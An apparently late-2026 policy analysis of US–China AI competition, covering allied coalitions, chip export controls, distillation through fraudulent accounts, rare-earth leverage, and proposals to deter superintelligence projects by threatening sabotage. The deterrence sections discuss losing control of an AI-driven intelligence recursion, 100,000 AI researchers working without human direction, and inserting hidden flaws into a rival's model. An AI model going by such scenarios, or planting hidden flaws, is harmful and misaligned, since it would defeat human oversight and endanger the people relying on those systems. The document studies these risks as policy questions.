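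The American AI export programme, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, is meant to sell allies complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, with help from federal lenders. By August 2026 it had applicants but no publicly named priority package.

The Gulf deals involve far more computing. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 will build and American firms will use. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. These deals give American companies electricity and capital, but they also put advanced chips in monarchies that might not meet Amodei's standard on repression.

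### Whether allies trust Washington

Joining Pax Silica requires little of a government, so a long list of members is weak evidence of trust. Allies' willingness to depend on American AI that Washington can switch off would be better evidence. Allies saw the risk of that dependence when the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 cut off all its users. Goujon and colleagues report a backlash among middle powers, where more people now see closed American models as a threat to national control. Nobody can revoke an open model that a country runs on its own computers, and Chinese companies offer strong ones cheaply. Each time Washington uses its control over allies' access, it gives them a reason to choose Chinese models.

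Many allies also want AI of their own. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), which announced the EU's signature in June, presented the pact as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty". The Commission had just adopted measures to strengthen that sovereignty, including a second Chips Act. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy weakens its bargaining position, and that a fragmented Europe suits American interests.

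Goujon and colleagues warn, though, that independence is expensive, because data centres and chip factories built for one national market will often run below efficient capacity. Governments may quietly accept Chinese money and components to make them affordable. Goujon and colleagues want allies to specialise and accept some dependence on one another, but they concede that American pressure tactics and trade disputes leave little room for this now.

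### How China may respond

The 2024 entente would require China to accept military inferiority, and it ties the benefits on offer to the promotion of democracy. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* welcomes the prospect of using AI to defeat censorship in autocracies. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that accepting the bargain would end Communist Party rule. O'Keefe's offer is easier to accept because it requires safety rules but not a change of government. He warns that if China builds its own chip industry, his plan would be "seriously weakened" without China as a member.

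How leaders describe China may also affect cooperation. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, argues that Amodei cannot expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". The letter cites research in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but notes that the research did not cover political leaders.

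In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, MIT physicist Tegmark argues that the strategy harms American security whatever one thinks of China. He thinks a coalition that wins the race will lose control of what it builds, because nobody knows how to control AGI. Amodei's 2026 essays partly answer this by adding safety rules and a slower pace, but both depend on the coalition keeping its lead.

So far, China has responded to technology restrictions with restrictions of its own. It limited exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 after American chip controls. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a licence to trade magnets containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths, then postponed the rule for a year under a trade truce. Goujon and colleagues expect more retaliation, but think a united coalition could eventually bring China to negotiate, because its economy depends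 on exports and both sides fear AI-enabled cyberattacks. They advise writing rules that focus on the networks to be protected rather than on China. The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but Chinese officials will understand that its references to economic coercion and non-market practices are about China.

A coalition that only finds new suppliers of minerals threatens China's bargaining power, but one that seeks military superiority, as the entente does, also threatens China's security. That gives Beijing much stronger grounds to believe it is being encircled.

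### Sharing control among allies

Allies would have less to fear from American control if they shared it. Pax Silica gives them little of that control. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes it as a hub-and-spoke model, in which the United States makes separate agreements with each partner. This lets Washington draw on each country's strengths but leaves the partners with less collective bargaining power. Every state in Amodei's coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs, so an American president could still cut off an ally's access to an AI model.

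O'Keefe would go further by having an international body set safety standards. Members would write the standards into national law, and inspectors and other members would check compliance. He suggests starting with something like CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and adding procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone. Recipient countries would help design their benefits and could choose among cheaper access to models, reserved computing capacity, training and cash.

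Offering allies access to frontier models as a benefit of joining the coalition creates a dilemma. An ally that receives a copy of a model can leave the coalition and keep it, but if the ally has only remote access, Washington can withdraw that access at any time.

Joint ownership might ease the problem. Intelsat, the consortium that 11 countries formed in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave members votes in proportion to their investment. The United States began with 61%, but important decisions also needed the support of members holding at least another 12.5%. Allies could own and finance frontier data centres on similar terms, with a rule that no single government could cut off a member. The United States would still have the largest share of votes, but it would have to give up the power it used over Fable 5.

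## Slowing China with export controls and other pressure

The size of the American lead depends partly on how fast China advances. The United States tries to slow Chinese developers mainly with export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools and related services abroad. It also limits American investment in Chinese AI firms and blacklists particular companies. American AI developers also try to stop Chinese firms from copying their models.

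### How fewer chips become a lead

A developer with fewer or worse chips has less compute, so it cannot train as large a model or run as many copies of a finished one. The number of copies matters more as AI takes over work such as programming. If both countries had the same model but China had an eighth of the compute, China could run 125,000 AI workers for every million in the United States. A shortage of chips also slows research, because researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it.

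A compute advantage can be converted into a lead in months by multiplying the number of doublings in the compute ratio by the doubling time. Suppose American developers always have eight times as much compute as Chinese ones, and the amount doubles every six months in both countries. Eight is three doublings, so Chinese developers reach any given level of compute 18 months after American ones.

Better algorithms shorten the lead that a compute advantage provides. If compute doubles every six months, and new methods used by both countries also halve the compute needed for a given result every six months, "effective" compute doubles every three months. An eightfold compute advantage then amounts to a lead of only nine months.

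| Effective compute doubles every | Lead with 8 times China's compute | Lead with 4 times China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 4 months |

The last column applies if China doubles its compute by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, which costs the United States one doubling time.

The calculation assumes that performance depends only on compute and algorithms, that both countries devote the same share of compute to training, and that China learns of new algorithms immediately but cannot copy finished models. Better secrecy about algorithms would lengthen the lead, and copying models would shorten it. The calculation would fail in an intelligence explosion, because the country with more AI researchers would also improve its algorithms faster, and its lead could keep growing.

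### The controls since 2022

The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories and kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China, according to congressional testimony by Chan (2026), a China researcher at the Brookings Institution. The Biden administration then restricted whole classes of chips and chipmaking tools. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a steady expansion of the controls since then, "albeit in fits and starts".

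| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them |
| October 2023 | New performance thresholds cover more chips |
| December 2024 | The US adds more tools, and blacklists companies across China's chip supply chain |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule would require licences for advanced chips worldwide |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China |
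| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | It agrees to allow sales of the much stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | It restricts Chinese firms' use of American chips in other countries |

### The position in December 2026

American companies may not sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or anything more advanced, to China. They may sell the H200, which is one generation older, if the Commerce Department approves each licence. The chips pass through the United States on their way from the factory so that the government can collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

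Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The main obstacle was Beijing, which required Chinese companies to get permission to buy the chips.

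ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips under Chinese import licences in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026)). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, or about 80,000 chips if they cost $30,000 each. On 17 November it said that it was no longer shipping H200s to China, although the sales are still legal (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

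The controls on chipmaking tools have changed less. China still cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so its factories use older deep ultraviolet machines and print the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass adds cost and defects. American rules also cover many other tools, but Dutch and Japanese companies can sell China some equipment that American companies cannot.

Chinese companies have avoided the limits on buying chips by renting them in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200s, counted across linked data centres. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The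 rule also requires licences for most advanced chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

The rule followed a dispute about enforcement. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Commerce then issued the rule with an unusual note that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National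 Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

Congress is close to going further. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
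- The Chip Security Act would require ways to track where exported chips are.
- The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking tools.

The first bill would barely change what Nvidia can sell today, but it would stop the president from lifting the ban at will, as he did with the H20. The third could matter more, because it would limit how many chips China can make. Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

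### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, collects its answers and sometimes its reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar outputs. This takes much less compute than developing the same abilities independently, so it is especially useful to a company short of chips. Chip controls do not prevent it, because collecting the outputs requires only an account with the American developer.

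In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The House select committee on China held a hearing on the subject, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", on 16 April. Chan told the committee that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented similar campaigns, run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. The American companies now share information to detect them.

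Chan wanted the campaigns stopped but did not think they fully explained China's progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese developers publish original methods that American researchers respect. For instance, DeepSeek designed a form of attention (the part of a model that relates words to one another) that uses less computation and memory.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a former technology executive now at the Asia Society, goes further and doubts that copying explains most Chinese advances. Graylin notes that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and that American laboratories also distil one another's models. Copying by Chinese firms is also easier to detect than copying by American firms, because American models run on their owners' servers, while anyone can download most Chinese models and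 use them unobserved.

The number of Chinese papers shows that China can do original work, but not how much of a particular model's ability comes from training on the outputs of Claude or GPT. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those outputs, which only the Chinese developers are in a position to do. If Chinese models depend heavily on this kind of distillation, better account checks might do more to preserve the American lead than another round of chip rules.

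### What the controls have achieved

Chinese developers complain of a chip shortage. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. But money does constrain other Chinese companies. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. So even without export controls, Chinese companies would probably have much less compute than American ones.

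Chinese chip output is growing quickly from a low base. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, plans to deliver 500,000 of its own. Chinese foundries hope to increase advanced chip production fivefold within one to two years. Chinese designs made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% before 2023.

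These chips are individually weak. By the makers' specifications, a 950PR does about half as many operations per second as an H200 in an 8-bit number format common in AI. The 100,000 H200s in one company's licence would therefore provide about as much computing power as a quarter of Huawei's planned 950PR output for the year. Huawei compensates by linking hundreds of chips into one system, but this uses more electricity.

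DeepSeek's use of Huawei's chips shows how far they have come. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were already handling a substantial part of the live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Serving users is easier to move to new hardware than training, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing. But each user served on a Huawei chip leaves more Nvidia capacity free for training. Graylin says Chinese developers have also already trained some models on domestic chips.

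Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have happened in data centres outside China. AI chips are also smuggled into China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records.

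Renting may matter more than either smuggling or sales of the H200. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. That is more than four times the company's annualised third-quarter revenue from licensed sales to China. If the forecast is even roughly right, renting was a bigger channel than the licensed sales that Washington spent much of 2026 arguing about.

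Chan concludes that the controls have slowed China in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the medium and long term. Chinese developers have stayed only months behind the American frontier, so any delay the controls caused has not stopped them from competing.

### Whether denial is worth its costs

Supporters argue that even a temporary delay is valuable. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee, said that the November rule would help protect America's lead (the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Those who expect superintelligence within a few years have the strongest reason to agree. If it arrives in 2029, slowing China until then matters much more than whether China has a better chip industry in 2035. But if AI develops over decades, the United States may gain only a brief advantage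 and end up with a permanent competitor.

Supporters also think Washington could bargain with the controls, relaxing them in return for Chinese limits on dangerous AI. But a control that Washington trades away no longer slows China, so Washington has to choose which purpose matters more. It has not yet made such a trade. President Trump and President Xi left their disputes over AI chips unresolved when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

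Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, set out the critics' case in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025. He argues that the controls have cost chip companies in America and allied countries hundreds of billions of dollars and pushed Huawei to rebuild the whole supply chain inside China, and that China's chip shortage will ease as its production grows. He notes that some supporters concede the controls might need a decade to give American developers a clear advantage, and that AGI may arrive well before then. He also thinks officials exaggerate the military danger, because the companies building China's best models are civilian and focus on civilian uses.

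The self-sufficiency argument explains more persuasively why China's drive for its own chips sped up than why it began. According to Chan, China set out in 2014, long before the 2022 controls, to lead every major segment of the semiconductor industry by 2030. Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports also suggests that it would protect its own chipmakers even if Washington lifted the controls. Repealing them now would give Chinese developers more compute and might not make Beijing abandon its plans.

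Triolo's second objection is that worldwide safety rules cannot work without China, and that China will not join them while the United States is trying to hold it back. American blacklists already make it harder for some Chinese organisations to attend international AI conferences. But Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI only days after the new chip rule, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This partly contradicts Triolo, because it shows that controls do not rule out an agreement in principle. An agreement with inspections would require much more of China, and could be harder to reach if Beijing thought the inspectors were helping Washington find China's chips.

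He also fears that Chinese leaders might attack or blockade Taiwan because they believed American companies were close to AGI and were using chips made by TSMC. Export controls are only part of this danger, since the American companies would depend on TSMC with or without them. But the controls remove one reason for restraint, because China has less to lose from a war if it already can't buy TSMC's best chips.

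Nvidia and some officials make a different case for selling chips to China. Huang argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach 2025) describes a similar view in the administration, which wanted as much of the world's AI as possible to run on American chips and models, even when the users are Chinese. On this view, if China depends on Nvidia's hardware and software, it has less reason to build its own, and Washington can threaten to cut it off.

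That leverage would be limited because chips keep working after they are sold, so Washington can threaten to withhold only future deliveries. It can cut off access to rented chips much faster, so the foreign data centres restricted by the November rule would give it more leverage than H200s in China. The leverage also depends on China continuing to rely on American chips, which it has been trying to stop doing. Huawei designed its 950PR chip to work more easily with programs written for Nvidia's chips, so that developers can switch with less effort.

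### China's rare earths

China can retaliate with its control of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in products from electric motors to missile guidance systems. In 2024 it mined 61% of the world's supply of the main rare earths used in magnets and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

In April 2025 Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earths. It has never suspended that requirement, which covers the dysprosium and terbium that manufacturers need for heat-resistant magnets. Beijing announced broader controls that October but suspended them under the trade truce, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension only until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). It has also paused restrictions on exports of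 gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States until 27 January (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*).

This pressure may already have affected American enforcement. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had delayed restrictions over Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. But the pressure did not stop Washington from issuing the November rule, and by early December Beijing had not brought back the suspended controls.

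China faces the same problem with rare earths that the United States faces with chips, because each cut-off gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. American and Australian companies are expanding, and Bloomberg Intelligence expects production outside China of the two main magnet metals to grow more than fourfold between 2024 and 2030, but it still projects a 36% shortfall. China can therefore expect to keep much of this leverage well after the proposed 18-month ban on Blackwell sales would expire.

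## Deterring both sides by the threat of sabotage

Export controls slow Chinese developers but not American ones. A system of deterrence would hold back both. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper describes "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance and so does not attempt one.

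### The argument

1. A state cannot safely let a rival build superintelligence first. If the rival controls it, the rival can dominate everyone else, and if the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger.
2. States can see such a project coming, because it needs huge data centres and because AI companies keep secrets badly.
3. They can disable the project at much less cost than accepting defeat or fighting a war.
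4. Each state therefore expects rivals to sabotage its own bid for superintelligence, and does not make one.

American and Chinese models are only months apart, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country could turn those months into an enormous lead through an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. They doubt that a rival would trust American promises to use the result peacefully, and they expect that even allies would worry because people might lose control of a recursion.

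The second and third premises depend on how companies build AI today. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars, give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and need chips from a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja also think security is remarkably lax at most AI companies.

Suppose an American company sets 100,000 AI systems to work as researchers on its next model, without human direction. Chinese intelligence finds out, and Beijing privately demands that the work stop. The company continues, and its training runs begin to fail for no clear reason. Washington must then decide whether to let the work go on, knowing that Beijing may escalate, or to accept limits that bind both countries. If American leaders foresee this, they may not let the company start the project.

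Hendrycks and colleagues forecast that states will behave this way whatever anyone advises. They also recommend that governments make the arrangement more stable, so that the United States and China approach superintelligence slowly and together. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, separates the forecast from the recommendation. He breaks the forecast into three steps and gives his probability for each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

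| Step | Probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the US has superintelligence | 70% | Even superintelligence may struggle to disable China's nuclear forces |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear American retaliation |
| The US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | American developers may be able to continue in protected sites |

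Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes, since 80% at each step would give 51%. The steps also affect one another, as Delaney acknowledges, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

### From espionage to open attack

The threat works through an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe actions. A state begins by spying on a rival's project. If it is alarmed by what it finds, it can move to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step shows the rival how seriously the state takes the project and gives the rival a chance to stop before the next one.

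Hendrycks and colleagues add measures to keep this from getting out of hand:

- Governments would tell one another which kinds of AI development they will not tolerate, and update these red lines as the technology changes.
- Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- States would avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that only an extreme attack could stop them.
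- Inspections and chips that report their location would help states tell dangerous projects from ordinary services.

Deterrence is one part of a three-part strategy. The second, non-proliferation, would keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, who have no data centres to lose and so would not fear sabotage. It would also help deterrence by limiting the number of projects that governments must watch. The third, competitiveness, would strengthen the United States through measures such as making more AI chips at home.

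But non-proliferation also conflicts with deterrence, because it requires AI companies to guard their models well, while deterrence requires them to remain exposed to foreign spies and saboteurs. Delaney's list of measures for people who favour MAIM includes not pursuing "level 5" security, the standard meant to keep out even the most capable states. China could then probably steal American models, which is what Aschenbrenner and Brundage most want to prevent. One defender of MAIM, in a comment on a critical essay, counts such theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap that makes a rival's AI threatening, but a government that wants to win the race could hardly accept it.

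### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM is deliberately named after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return, but the resemblance between the two is limited.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress toward superintelligence |
| How visible the trigger is | Satellites and radar detect missiles in flight | Analysts must infer it from data centres, chips and secret research |
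| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the rival has superintelligence |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Damages the rival's AI project |
| Whether it ends the danger | It cannot undo the attack, but the prospect of it makes attacking pointless | It may only delay the project until the rival rebuilds |
| What stability requires | Retaliatory weapons that survive an attack | AI projects that remain vulnerable to attack |

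Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack each of them. Two of these features are that a victim knows who attacked it and that its means of retaliation survive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because the fear of sabotage can deter a state that would never learn who was responsible, and because the saboteur acts before anyone has attacked it. This answers two of the seven objections, but the trigger for sabotage is still unclear and hard to observe, and the effect of sabotage is still doubtful.

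Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China, unlike Iran, could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

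*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference in a formula. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of the strike, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. Suppose the strike costs 1 and retaliation would cost 100. An attacker with a 90% chance of disarming its enemy needs a prize worth about 12. With a 10% chance, it needs one worth 910. Secure retaliatory weapons push π toward zero, so no realistic prize is large enough.

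Nothing similar restrains a race to AGI in this model, because the loser has no way to retaliate once the winner has AGI. Waiting is also unsafe for the loser, which will be ruined too if the winner loses control. MAIM tries to restrain the race by threatening sabotage earlier, while the rival's project is still vulnerable. As Mazarr points out, a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack, so each side has a reason to try to get there quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can move to a system based on verification.

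### Red lines and poor visibility

A state that threatens sabotage has to decide which action by a rival would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as the trigger. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, objects that this is about the latest point at which a state could react. If a recursion produced superintelligence within days or weeks, the state that made the threat might have no time to respond.

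If the line were drawn early enough to be safe, a lot of ordinary work would cross it. Models improve broadly, so one that a company trains to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot predict how good a model will be, and they can improve it further after training. A country could also advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a fight, a tactic known as salami slicing.

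Foreign governments would know less about a project's progress than its developers do. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres, the easiest things to count, are unreliable guides to progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because much of the advance came from better algorithms. Progress may also come in sudden jumps, and a government has to watch many laboratories at once. The spying this requires also creates tension, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal the research too.

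Arnold describes two ways American analysts could misjudge China. They might see it stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and set off a round of sabotage and retaliation. Or they might miss a new type of model and do nothing until China was dominant. A government that fears the second error more than the first will tend to attack on weak evidence.

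Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. Delaney points out that nobody has defined exactly what would get a Russian aircraft shot down near NATO territory, but the uncertainty makes Russia more careful. Hendrycks and Khoja add that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If talks fail to make a line clear, a first act of minor sabotage can.

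This answers the complaint about vagueness well, because a state knows what its own laboratories are doing and can stay well short of a threshold whose exact position is uncertain. It helps less with the problem of visibility. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only estimate within a wide range how much progress there had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, and would also have to judge whether runaway acceleration was about to begin.

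Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja would avoid this by starting with espionage and gradually replacing it with agreed monitoring. Their approach is plausible only while espionage works reasonably well. It may work against American companies with poor security, but Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to penetrate.

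### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks alone could stop a determined country from developing AI. A company can rebuild a damaged data centre or move its training elsewhere. Abecassis adds that developers track a model closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the strategy games Abecassis has taken part in, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides but never halted either.

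A delay matters more when the lead is short, as with a voluntary pause for safety. So sabotage is most useful to a country close behind, which also has the least reason to panic. A country far behind would need repeated attacks or a much more destructive one.

The threat of delay may also be too weak to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of the RAND Corporation, argue that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Abecassis concludes that the threat would have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets outside AI, which is much more likely to lead to war.

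Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state would not have to halt its whole programme, because the threat would apply to especially dangerous methods, above all recursion. A state could avoid sabotage by developing AI more slowly and keeping people involved. If it went ahead anyway, it would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. On this account, MAIM can be useful even if it only slows a race. Delaney adds that China might insert hidden flaws into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The US military could then hesitate to rely on the model, and it is hard to gain a decisive advantage without military use.

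These replies show that sabotage could make a race slower and more expensive, but not that it could stop a government that believed its survival depended on winning. Under the first premise, both governments believe this.

### Willingness to attack, and the danger of attacking by mistake

Deterrence also requires leaders who would carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. The 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even sabotage by cyberattack carries some risk for China. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither country has the non-nuclear means to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland.

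Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that leaders who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. But the paper does not rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might take the same risk if a rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

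Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what is at stake, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They reject RAND's charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and a rival that disrupts its project is defending itself. Lawyers may accept this argument, but an American president whose data centres had just been attacked probably would not.

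If leaders did become willing to attack, misjudgements would be more dangerous. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity. In Arnold's account of how this balance could fail, each side expects the other to attack if it believes superintelligence is near, and thinks that whoever is attacked first loses, so each feels pressure to attack first.

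Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these objections apply to racing to superintelligence in general. In their view, poor information and sudden breakthroughs would push states toward early attacks even without MAIM, and an agreed escalation ladder with regular talks would at least make those attacks smaller and easier to interpret.

Whether they are right depends on what leaders already believe. Mazarr says most reports indicate that Chinese officials do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. If so, an American doctrine of sabotage could create the fear it is meant to manage, and Chinese officials might see an open threat as preparation for the one-sided campaign that some Americans favour. If Chinese leaders already expect superintelligence to decide everything, the fear already exists and rules for handling it would be valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025),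 in *Against racing to AGI*, could not determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

### Protected data centres

The milder forms of sabotage may stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect governments and companies to guard frontier projects much more closely as the stakes rise, and to use large numbers of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Better surveillance would also make covert sabotage harder. A rival might then be able to threaten only missile strikes. It could start a nuclear crisis over a data centre that it wrongly believed was training the most advanced model, perhaps because the other side had begun hiding its work.

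Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country that protected its project now would fall behind its competitors, because protection takes time and money. They would also treat heavy protection as a warning, since they think a state that hardens its data centres, ignores milder sabotage and refuses to talk has revealed its intentions. The defender of MAIM who counted theft as sabotage goes further and suggests that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre while it is still being built. This would be a clearer red line, because construction is easier to see than research. But it would also make a defensive measure grounds for attack, when fear of sabotage is itself a good reason to build underground.

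Abecassis prefers to draw the line earlier still, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments could monitor both more easily and would have time to respond. But the world would give up many of the benefits of advanced AI, or wait longer for them. Such a line would also need some agreement about which data centres are allowed, and deterrence would then become a way of enforcing a treaty.

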